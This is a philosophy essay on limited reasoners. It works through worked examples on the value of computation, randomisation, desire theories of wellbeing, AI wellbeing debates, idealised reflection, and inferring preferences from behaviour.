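I. J. Good, who introduced evolving probabilities, also proposed that rational agents should maximise expected utility while "taking into account deliberation costs", which he called "type II" rationality (quoted in Russell and Subramanian, *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*). The value of a computation is then the expected utility of the choice the agent will make after the computation, minus the expected utility of the choice it would make now, minus the cost of computing. *Reflection and action under scarce resources* defines this value in terms of the probabilities that the agent might assign to relevant propositions after computing.

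The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied this idea to programs that decide what to compute next. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of one of their chapters, lists two cases where computing is pointless: when the resources it uses are worth more than the gain, and when it can't change the choice. An omniscient agent is always in the second case, which is why, under the standard theory, Watson should not look at the note.

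Suppose the agent with NUMBER doesn't know the factors of its number and has a credence of 0.5 that the number is prime. It can accept or decline a bet that wins 10 if the number is prime and loses 10 if it is composite. It also has a random test that every prime passes and that any composite number passes with probability 1/2 in each round.

Without testing, the bet is worth 0 on average, the same as declining. If the agent runs one round of testing, it will bet only if the number passes. The number is prime with probability 0.5, in which case the agent wins 10. It is composite but passes with probability 0.25, in which case the agent loses 10. The plan is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. With two rounds, the probability that the number is composite but passes both falls to 0.125, and the plan is worth 3.75. The second round adds 1.25, and a third would add 0.625.

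These are the values before any testing. The agent needs the second round only if the number passes the first, which happens with probability 0.75, so once it has passed, the second round is worth 1.25/0.75, or about 1.67. The table gives the value of the next round at each stage, before subtracting its cost.

| Rounds passed so far | Credence in "prime" | Value of betting now | Value of one more round |
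|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 6.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 7.78 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 8.82 | 0.29 |

If each round costs 0.75, the agent should test until the number fails or has passed three rounds, and bet if it passes all three. It will lose one such bet in nine. A fourth round would catch half of the remaining composite numbers but would cost more than it saved. If each round costs 3, the agent shouldn't test at all.

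Looking only one round ahead can be a mistake. Suppose the bet loses 40 instead of 10 if the number is composite. If the number passes one round, the agent's credence of 0.67 that it is prime is still too low to bet, so the agent will decline whatever the result. The first round alone is therefore worth nothing, and an agent that evaluates one round at a time will never start. But three rounds together are worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.0625 × 40 = 2.5, because the agent will accept the bet if the number passes all three.

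### Deciding how long to decide

Working out the table also takes time. The agent might do better to guess how many rounds to run, but deciding whether to guess takes time too, and so does deciding how long to spend on that decision. If the agent must calculate the value of each calculation before doing it, it can never start.

Lipman's 1991 paper treats this regress as a problem for the theorist. Suppose an agent's payoff depends on whether a 500-digit number is prime. The theorist starts with the agent's available actions and adds ways of choosing among them, such as computing the answer. The agent may be unsure whether its calculator can handle the number, so the theorist also adds ways of choosing among methods, such as buying a book of algorithms, and so on. Lipman proves that if there is a limit on how much a single computation can reveal, this process eventually reaches a set of options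 that needs no additions, because it already includes every way the agent could reduce its uncertainty about the options in it.

Going through stages 1, 2, 3 and so on isn't always enough, because a procedure might use one computation from each stage in turn and so belong to no finite stage. Lipman therefore extends the construction beyond the finite stages. The theorist carries out this construction, while the agent picks whatever option seems best to it. The result shows that we can consistently model a limited agent as choosing the way of deciding that seems best to it. It doesn't help the agent decide, because the model takes as given how good each option seems to the agent.

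Elga and Rayo accept that at some point an agent has to pick an option without first weighing the pros and cons of deciding that way. Their rule for choosing is a standard for theorists to assess Watson's decision, so Watson doesn't have to calculate expected utilities himself.

Russell and Subramanian respond by optimising the agent's program instead of each decision. They point out that finding the best computation for a particular decision is often harder than the decision itself. A program must also find the right answer in time, and a chess program that would eventually find the right move might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. They call an agent bounded-optimal if its program does at least as well in its environment as any other program its hardware could run. For example, a designer who expects many bets like the one in the table, at 0.75 per round, can build in the rule "test up to three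 times, and bet if the number passes them all". The agent can then follow the rule without considering how long to think.

This is the most convincing of the three replies, because it ends the regress without another decision by the agent. But the best program overall may handle an unusual case badly. For example, an agent with the three-round rule would stop too early if the stake were 10,000. Someone also has to find the program, which a designer can do before the agent has to act, but a person choosing their own habits must spend their own time finding it.

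### When it helps to choose at random

An agent might avoid deliberating by tossing a coin. Icard (2019) sets out the standard argument in *Why Be Random?* that choosing at random never beats the best available option. The expected utility of a random choice is a weighted average of the expected utilities of the options, and an average can't exceed the largest of them. After one pass in the table, betting is worth 3.33 and declining is worth 0, so tossing a coin is worth 1.67.

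Icard argues that there are still two good reasons to randomise. One is that the agent has run out of time to think and the best option it has found involves chance. A footballer taking a penalty may be unable to outguess the goalkeeper, but can choose a side at random so that the goalkeeper guesses correctly only half the time. An agent testing for primes has a similar reason to pick its bases at random if someone might choose a composite number to fool it.

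Saving computing time is a less likely reason to randomize. Icard reports that most researchers in the field now believe that P = BPP. If so, any yes-or-no problem that a randomized algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small probability of error also has a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm.

The other good reason is limited memory, which applies even if deliberation takes no time or effort. In Icard's example, an agent must guess whether a coin lands heads 99 per cent of the time or 90 per cent, when both are equally likely. The agent sees a long series of tosses but can remember only its current guess. The best deterministic strategy is to guess 99 per cent until the first tails and 90 per cent from then on. This is right about 68 per cent of the time after 100 tosses, but hardly better than chance after 500, because by then even the 99 per cent coin has almost certainly landed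 tails at least once.

The agent does better if, after switching to 90 per cent, it has a probability of about 0.03 of switching back each time the coin lands heads. It is then right about 77 per cent of the time, however long the series. The argument about averages doesn't apply here, because the agent makes a new random choice after each toss. If it instead chose one of the deterministic strategies at random before the first toss, its accuracy would still be close to chance after 500 tosses.

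In another of Icard's examples, a driver passes 35 stop signs. There is a one in ten chance of a police officer at each sign, and the wear on the car gets worse with every stop. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and drive through three, but a driver who can't remember earlier signs can't follow it. That driver does better by driving through each sign with probability 0.1 than by always stopping or never stopping.

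An agent looking for factors of 341 can benefit in the same way. Suppose it does one division at a time and forgets which of the seven possible prime divisors it has tried. If it always starts with 2, it will keep dividing by 2 and never find a factor. If it picks a divisor at random each time, it has a 79 per cent chance of finding 11 within ten attempts. An agent that could remember what it had tried would need at most seven attempts.

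## What an agent values and what is good for it

Decision theory takes as given how much an agent values each outcome. Theories of wellbeing try to explain what makes an outcome good for the agent, and many refer to what the agent believes or would conclude on reflection. These seldom specify whether the agent must have derived the belief or whether its information only has to entail it.

### Getting what one wants

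According to desire theories of wellbeing, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want for its own sake. On the objective version, the desired thing only has to happen. The philosopher Shelly Kagan objects with the case of someone who loves prime numbers and hopes that the number of atoms in the universe is prime. If it is, the theory implies that this person is better off, even though they will never find out and the number has nothing to do with the quality of their life.

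Heathwood's *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (2006) answers such cases with a subjective version of desire satisfactionism. On this view, a person benefits when they want something for its own sake and believe at the time that they have it. The benefit equals the intensity of the desire. If they believe they don't have it, they are harmed by the same amount, and if they believe neither, the desire doesn't affect their welfare.

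Suppose a woman has just moved into house number 341. She wants, for its own sake, to live at a composite number, and the intensity of this desire is 10. She knows her house number and the rules of arithmetic, so her information entails that she has what she wants, but she hasn't looked for factors. On the objective version, she gained 10 when she moved in. On the subjective version, she gained 10 if implicit belief is enough and nothing if she has to derive the belief.

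Heathwood doesn't discuss underived consequences, but the subjective version makes sense only if it requires a derived belief. If implicit belief were enough, the woman would benefit from a fact she has never noticed, which the theory was meant to rule out. Also, someone with one undetected contradiction in their beliefs would implicitly believe everything, including that each of their desires was satisfied and that it wasn't. The gains and losses would cancel, and their wellbeing would be exactly zero.

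Heathwood also argues that being pleased that something is so is just wanting it for its own sake and believing that it is so. This makes subjective desire satisfaction the same theory as a form of hedonism, the view that wellbeing consists in pleasure. His account of pleasure gives another reason to require that the agent has derived the belief, since nobody is pleased that their house number is composite before realising that it is.

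Other theories list things that are good for people whether or not they want them, and knowledge is often on the list. If people knew everything their knowledge entailed, a child who learned the axioms of arithmetic would at once gain the good of knowing every theorem. So these theories also need a distinction between what a person has derived and what their knowledge entails. Some lists also include reasoning, and a logically omniscient agent might miss that good because it would have nothing to work out.

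### Believing it on six days in ten

Suppose the woman tries a few random divisors every morning and forgets the result overnight. She finds the factor 11 on six mornings in ten. On the other mornings she may suspend judgement or wrongly conclude that 341 is prime. The table shows how much this one desire contributes to her wellbeing.

| Theory | Morning when she finds 11 | Morning when she doesn't | Average |
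|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Subjective, if she otherwise suspends judgement | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Subjective, if she otherwise concludes "prime" | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Subjective, weighted by credence | 10 | −3.8 | 4.5 |

The last row is based on a suggestion in one of Heathwood's notes that the benefit might depend on the strength of the belief as well as the desire. Heathwood gives no formula. The row takes the agent's credence that 341 is composite, subtracts her credence that it is prime, and multiplies the result by the intensity of the desire. The calculation assumes that when she fails, her credence is 0.31 that 341 is composite and 0.69 that it is prime, as an agent's might be after trying 2, 3, 5 and 7 as divisors.

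An average of 6 describes a typical morning in one woman's life. But if the ten attempts were ten runs of a language model, and each run were a separate believer, six would gain 10, four would gain nothing and none would gain 6. We also can't say that she believes whatever her method usually returns, because she would then gain 10 even on the mornings when she is disappointed to conclude that her number is prime.

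On the subjective version, if the woman could choose her own inference procedure, one that answers "composite" to every number would give her the full 10 every day, even if she lived at 337, which is prime. Forrester, in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, objects to Heathwood's theory on these grounds. If believing that our desires are satisfied were enough to improve our lives, deceiving ourselves would often be easier than getting what we want. Heathwood accepts that a deceived life can be high in wellbeing but holds that it does badly on other scales, such as dignity or achievement. For readers who disagree, Heathwood offers a variant in which a true belief adds more wellbeing.

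Forrester proposes a stricter condition, that a person benefits only while they are aware that they have what they want. Awareness here means conscious knowledge, so a lucky guess isn't enough. The person must also recognise what they have under the same description they want it under. Lois Lane, who wants to kiss Superman but not Clark Kent, benefits from kissing Superman in uniform until she learns that he is Clark Kent. Similarly, the woman at 341 must recognise that her number is composite, not just know that it is 341.

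A rival explanation is that people usually also want to know whether their other desires are satisfied, and that this further desire goes unmet in cases like Kagan's. Forrester replies with the example of a dog that wants its owner home while the owner is hiding in the bathroom. The dog has no concept of knowledge, so it can't want to know that its owner is home, but it still seems to benefit only when it finds out. This good reply suggests that some theories of wellbeing need derived belief even for animals that can't describe what they derive.

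### The wellbeing of language agents

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some existing AI systems may have lives that can go well or badly. Their main example is the language agent, which combines a language model with a store of sentences and a routine for making plans. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues put such agents in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent kept a "memory stream" of what it had observed and concluded. One agent, whose initial description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents and asked what they would like to do there.

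Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that such an agent believes a sentence if it is written in the memory stream, and desires something if the stream contains a sentence that begins "You desire that". They argue that the agent would also have beliefs and desires on most other accounts of what these are. If desire theories of wellbeing are right, things then go well for the agent when it gets what it wants.

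The accounts disagree, however, about consequences the agent hasn't written down. Suppose it wants everyone in town to have an invitation. Its stream lists the residents and records each invitation separately, but doesn't contain the sentence "Everyone has an invitation." On the objective version of the desire theory, the agent benefits as soon as it invites the last resident. On Heathwood's version, combined with the storage account of belief, it benefits only when it writes that sentence. Park's agents regularly prompt the language model to draw general conclusions from their memories, and an agent might write the sentence in one run but not in another.

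Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely on the ordinary desire theory, so they don't need the agent to believe that its desire is satisfied. They mention, but don't defend, a view on which pleasure consists of belief and desire and need not be conscious. If that view is Heathwood's, adding a line to a text file could be a pleasure. That seems a good reason to doubt either the theory of pleasure or the claim that the line is a belief.

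*Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing* (2025) argues that both the behaviour and the architecture of these agents cast doubt on whether they have the mental states that wellbeing requires. Fanciullo, in *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?*, argues that the leading versions of the main theories of wellbeing don't imply that any current system has it. For example, many desire theorists count only genuine desires, to exclude a compulsion to turn on every radio one sees. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire*, a talk abstract, points out that systems without consciousness would lack wellbeing if genuine desires must be connected to experience. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest instead that a desire is genuine if it comes from reasoning about how to achieve one's goals, which a language agent can do.

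The systems' answers are also unstable. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compared what models said they preferred with what they chose, and found agreement only for some models and conditions. In a second experiment, altering the questions generally changed the answers, though not at random. This weakens the case that the language model has stable desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would expect a language agent to be more consistent, because its desires are sentences in a file that persist from one call to the next.

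The most common objection is that only conscious beings have wellbeing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that anything that can have goods such as satisfied desires or knowledge can have wellbeing, and that most theories of these goods don't mention consciousness. They imagine a being that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences, then give it one constant experience of a white visual field. The white field seems to make no difference to whether its satisfied desires are good for it. They conclude that consciousness isn't what makes satisfied desires good for a being.

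In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Veit replies that the white field is the wrong kind of experience. On Veit's view, wellbeing depends on the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, and the being's feelings must be connected to its desires. Veit adds that health may be a good, and plants can be healthy, but this doesn't give plants wellbeing. Veit also imagines a person with a desire that never enters their consciousness. If someone told them that this desire had been guiding their actions and was now satisfied, they wouldn't think their life had improved.

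Veit's last example is persuasive, but it involves a desire that can never become conscious, and an underived belief is different. The woman at 341 can find out at any time that she has what she wants, and would be glad to. Forrester's condition gives the right result in both cases, and it excludes computers if they aren't conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim only a significant probability that some AI systems have wellbeing. They compare harming one of these systems to pressing a button that wins you ten dollars but has a 10 per cent chance of causing a real person to be tortured, which would clearly be wrong.

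### What one would want after perfect reflection

An agent may also have to work out what it desires. Pollock argues in *Evaluative Cognition* that no real agent could store a complete ranking of the situations it might face. With 150 yes-or-no features that matter to the agent, the ranking would need about 2³⁰⁰ entries. The agent could instead store about 300 values for separate features and add them up to compare two situations. It would also store exceptions, for example that vanilla ice cream is worth less after a dill pickle. Most of its preferences therefore follow from its stored values, and it has derived only a few of them.

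Some philosophers define a person's good as what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts and had worked out what those facts entail. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt counts only the desires that would survive repeated and vivid exposure to all the relevant information. In "Facts and Values" (1986), Peter Railton appeals to what a fully informed version of a person, free of errors in reasoning, would want the actual person to want. These definitions handle simple mistakes. Someone who wants to drink from a river without knowing that it is polluted would not want to after learning that it is.

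Suppose a person's values and all the relevant facts together form a consistent knowledge base. It may entail that one option is better for them or leave the matter open, but it can't entail that the option is both better and worse. Perfect reasoning therefore gives at most one answer, although actual reflection can give several.

Take someone deciding whether to accept a job abroad. The work counts 3 in its favour, the distance from her parents counts 4 against, and the chance to live near old friends counts 2 in favour. The total is +1, so her values entail that she should go. If she has time to think about only two of these, chosen at random, the result depends on which two:

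- The work and her parents give −1, so she stays.
- The work and her friends give +5, so she goes.
- Her parents and her friends give −2, so she stays.

She stays two times in three, although her own values favour going. More time to think would correct this, but it can't correct the effects of order when reflection changes her values. Suppose she believes that she should always take the job that does the most good and never live far from her parents. The job that does the most good is abroad, so she has to give up one principle. If she tends to keep whichever she thought about first, whether she goes will depend on which one that was. Either way, she ends up with consistent values and no reason to reconsider. Asking what her original principles entail doesn't settle whether she should go, because they contradict each other given the facts and so entail both answers.

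In "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), David Sobel raised a related problem about experience. To compare two lives, an adviser has to know what living each one is like. If the adviser lives them one after another, the first affects how the second feels. For example, someone who has already led a worldly life can't experience life in a sheltered religious community the way someone who has known nothing else does. The adviser could forget each life before starting the next and remember them all at the end, but we have no reason to trust the judgement of someone who has just recovered several lifetimes of memories.

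Connie Rosati also questioned the adviser's authority in a 1995 paper. According to a review by Norlin (1995), she argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. An adviser who has absorbed so much information may have become someone whose wishes mean little to the actual person. The theory also starts from the person's current motives, even though these may conflict with her ideals. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among her motives, so the theory can already take them into account. This answers the complaint about ideals but not the one about order, because a person's ideals can conflict with each other.

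Railton's version partly restores the connection, since the adviser considers what the actual person should want and not what would suit the adviser. Heathwood objects that nothing guarantees the adviser will be benevolent. He also thinks desire theories don't need an adviser to explain the polluted river example. Drinking satisfies the person's thirst, which is good in itself, but the resulting illness frustrates many other desires, so drinking is bad for them overall.

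Another objection is that it is unclear why we should idealise at all. We prefer a good reasoner's answer about 341 because there is a right answer to find. *Against Utilitarianism*, a forum post about Sobel's paper, quotes the claim that most defenders of ideal advisers don't think the adviser discovers an independent truth. They think the adviser's response makes something good. If so, we can't defend careful reflection as more likely to get the answer right. This objection seems answerable when the person's values already entail a verdict, as with the three considerations, because careful reasoning then has something to get right. The objection has more force when the outcome depends on order.

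The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied idealisation to humanity as a whole in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a very powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. For example, suppose Fred asks for box A because he wants the diamond he thinks is inside, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's extrapolated volition is to have box B.

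Yudkowsky anticipated that such predictions could vary. He called a person's extrapolated wishes "spread" when they are unpredictable or random, and "muddle" when they contradict themselves. The AI would act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agreed with little spread or muddle. Applying this rule to one person's wishes is the best reply to the problem of order. The woman with two conflicting principles would get no verdict on the job abroad. But she would reject a job that was far away and did less good than one near home, whichever order she reflected in, so that verdict would stand.

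This reply works, but it leaves many important choices open, such as which orders of reflection to include and how much agreement to require. We might instead say that if different orders of reflection favour different lives, neither life is better for the person. A more radical objection comes from *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’*, a dialogue between two researchers, one of whom argues that agents keep meeting new kinds of things that they have not yet formed any attitude towards. If so, an agent's present values might entail nothing about much of its future, however well it reasoned.

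### Moral verdicts that nobody has derived

Suppose someone believes it is wrong to cause animals serious suffering just for the pleasure of eating them. He also believes that the chickens on a certain farm suffer seriously and that he buys them only because he likes the taste. He has never put these beliefs together. They entail that he is acting wrongly, but it would be odd to say he already thinks so, since he buys the chickens with a clear conscience.

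In Jago's terms, he is committed to the verdict but doesn't yet believe it. When someone points out such a verdict, people often give up one of the beliefs that led to it instead of accepting it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit showed that several plausible principles together lead to what he called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives were barely worth living. Many readers responded by rejecting one of the principles. They hadn't believed the repugnant conclusion before they heard of it, so they weren't changing their minds about it.

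A moral verdict that nobody has derived is therefore a poor guide to what people value, because they might reject the principles that entail it once they discovered it. This also matters for extrapolated volition, since if we work out what follows from people's stated principles, we may reach conclusions that would make them revise those principles.

It is also unclear whether uncertainty about morality can be rational. Many philosophers think that basic moral truths are a priori (we can know them by thinking alone) and hold in every possible world. If they are right and rational credences must be coherent, it is irrational to be uncertain about a true moral principle, but not about the facts.

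But coherence also rules out doubt about whether 341 is prime. If we excuse someone for not having done that calculation, we should also excuse them for not having worked out what their moral principles imply about a difficult case. Uncertainty about the principles themselves needs a separate defence. A person can check whether 341 is prime with a method that is certain to finish, but there is no agreed method for finding out whether suffering matters more than freedom. The true principle may not follow from anything they accept, in which case more deduction wouldn't find it. If anything, that makes their uncertainty easier to excuse, since they haven't overlooked a consequence of their own beliefs.

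Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that some philosophers would treat doubt about whether wellbeing requires consciousness like doubt about the facts, and give weight to each possibility when deciding what to do. Others reject this approach. The two kinds of doubt can be hard to separate in practice, because someone who is unsure about a verdict may not know whether they are unsure of a principle or of what it implies.

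### Inferring values from behaviour

We can watch what an agent does to find out what it values, but an odd choice may come from either an odd goal or a missed inference. The usher in the earlier example has 341 chairs and sets out 17 rows of 20. She may have wanted to use all the chairs in equal rows and failed to see that 11 rows of 31 would do it, or she may just prefer 340 chairs.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that she wants to use all the chairs and a 10 per cent chance that she prefers 340. If she would find the factors only six times in ten, the probability that she wants to use all the chairs but missed the inference is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, compared with 0.1 that she prefers 340. The observer should be about 78 per cent confident that she missed the inference. But if the observer assumes that she is logically omniscient, the observer must rule out a missed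 inference and conclude with certainty that she prefers 340 chairs.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman described a program that infers what an agent wants while allowing for false beliefs, random errors and temptation. To represent errors, they assumed that an agent takes an action with probability proportional to e^(αU), where U is the action's expected utility and α measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. To represent temptation, they divided the value of a reward *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures impatience.

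For example, suppose *k* is 1 and someone values a doughnut at 10 and a meal at a vegetarian café at 20. One doughnut shop is 4 steps from home. The café is 8 steps away, and the route passes another doughnut shop after 6 steps. At home, the nearer doughnut is worth 10/5 = 2 and the café 20/9, or about 2.2, so the person sets out for the café. At the second shop, the doughnut is worth 10 and the café only 20/3, or about 6.7, so they stop for a doughnut. An observer who assumed consistent preferences would have trouble explaining why someone who wanted a doughnut walked to the more distant shop. The program can infer that the person prefers the café but gave in to temptation. When Evans and colleagues showed people similar choices, they too explained them by mistakes and temptation.

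This method works only if the researchers have listed the right kinds of error. The agents in the model may have false beliefs about which restaurants are open, but they work out the consequences of those beliefs perfectly when they plan. Unless someone added limited inference to the model, the program would have to attribute the usher's missed factor to random error or an odd preference.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that this dependence on assumptions is unavoidable in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They describe an agent by a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour. At least three combinations always fit it:

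- The agent is perfectly rational, and all it wants is to do exactly what it does.
- The agent is perfectly irrational, always does the worst thing by its own standards, and wants to avoid doing exactly what it does.
- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward function.

We can't rule these three combinations out by preferring simpler explanations, because they are about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies a planner and a reward function. Any such program can also produce the behaviour, with a fixed number of extra instructions, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Each of the three combinations needs only that shortest program and a few more instructions. The true explanation includes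 a detailed account of human desires and mistakes, so it is probably more complex.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, reach a similar result for systems described as pursuing a goal in the environment they believe they are in. They prove that every system fits at least one such description, possibly a trivial one, and that most fit many. They also prove that only deterministic behaviour can be the unique best way to pursue a goal. If an agent acts at random, then whatever goal we attribute to it, some other behaviour would serve that goal equally well. The exception is an agent with limited memory, like the driver who can't remember earlier stop signs, for whom acting at random may be the only best policy.

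We may still be able to learn what people value despite these results. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions that the behaviour doesn't supply, but people share many of these. For example, we assume that someone who loses at chess usually wanted to win. Another approach is to learn an agent's typical mistakes from tasks where we know its goal, and allow for them elsewhere. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated agents in 2019. Learning how an agent plans could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network they used to imitate planning introduced errors that outweighed the gain.

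We can also show the usher that 341 is 11 × 31. If she then rearranges the chairs into 11 rows of 31, she probably missed the inference, and if she leaves them alone, she may have wanted 340 all along. Armstrong and Mindermann's three explanations would still fit whatever she did. To use this test, we have to assume that people generally act on what they want once someone points out a consequence they missed, but we already assume this whenever we try to change someone's mind by argument.
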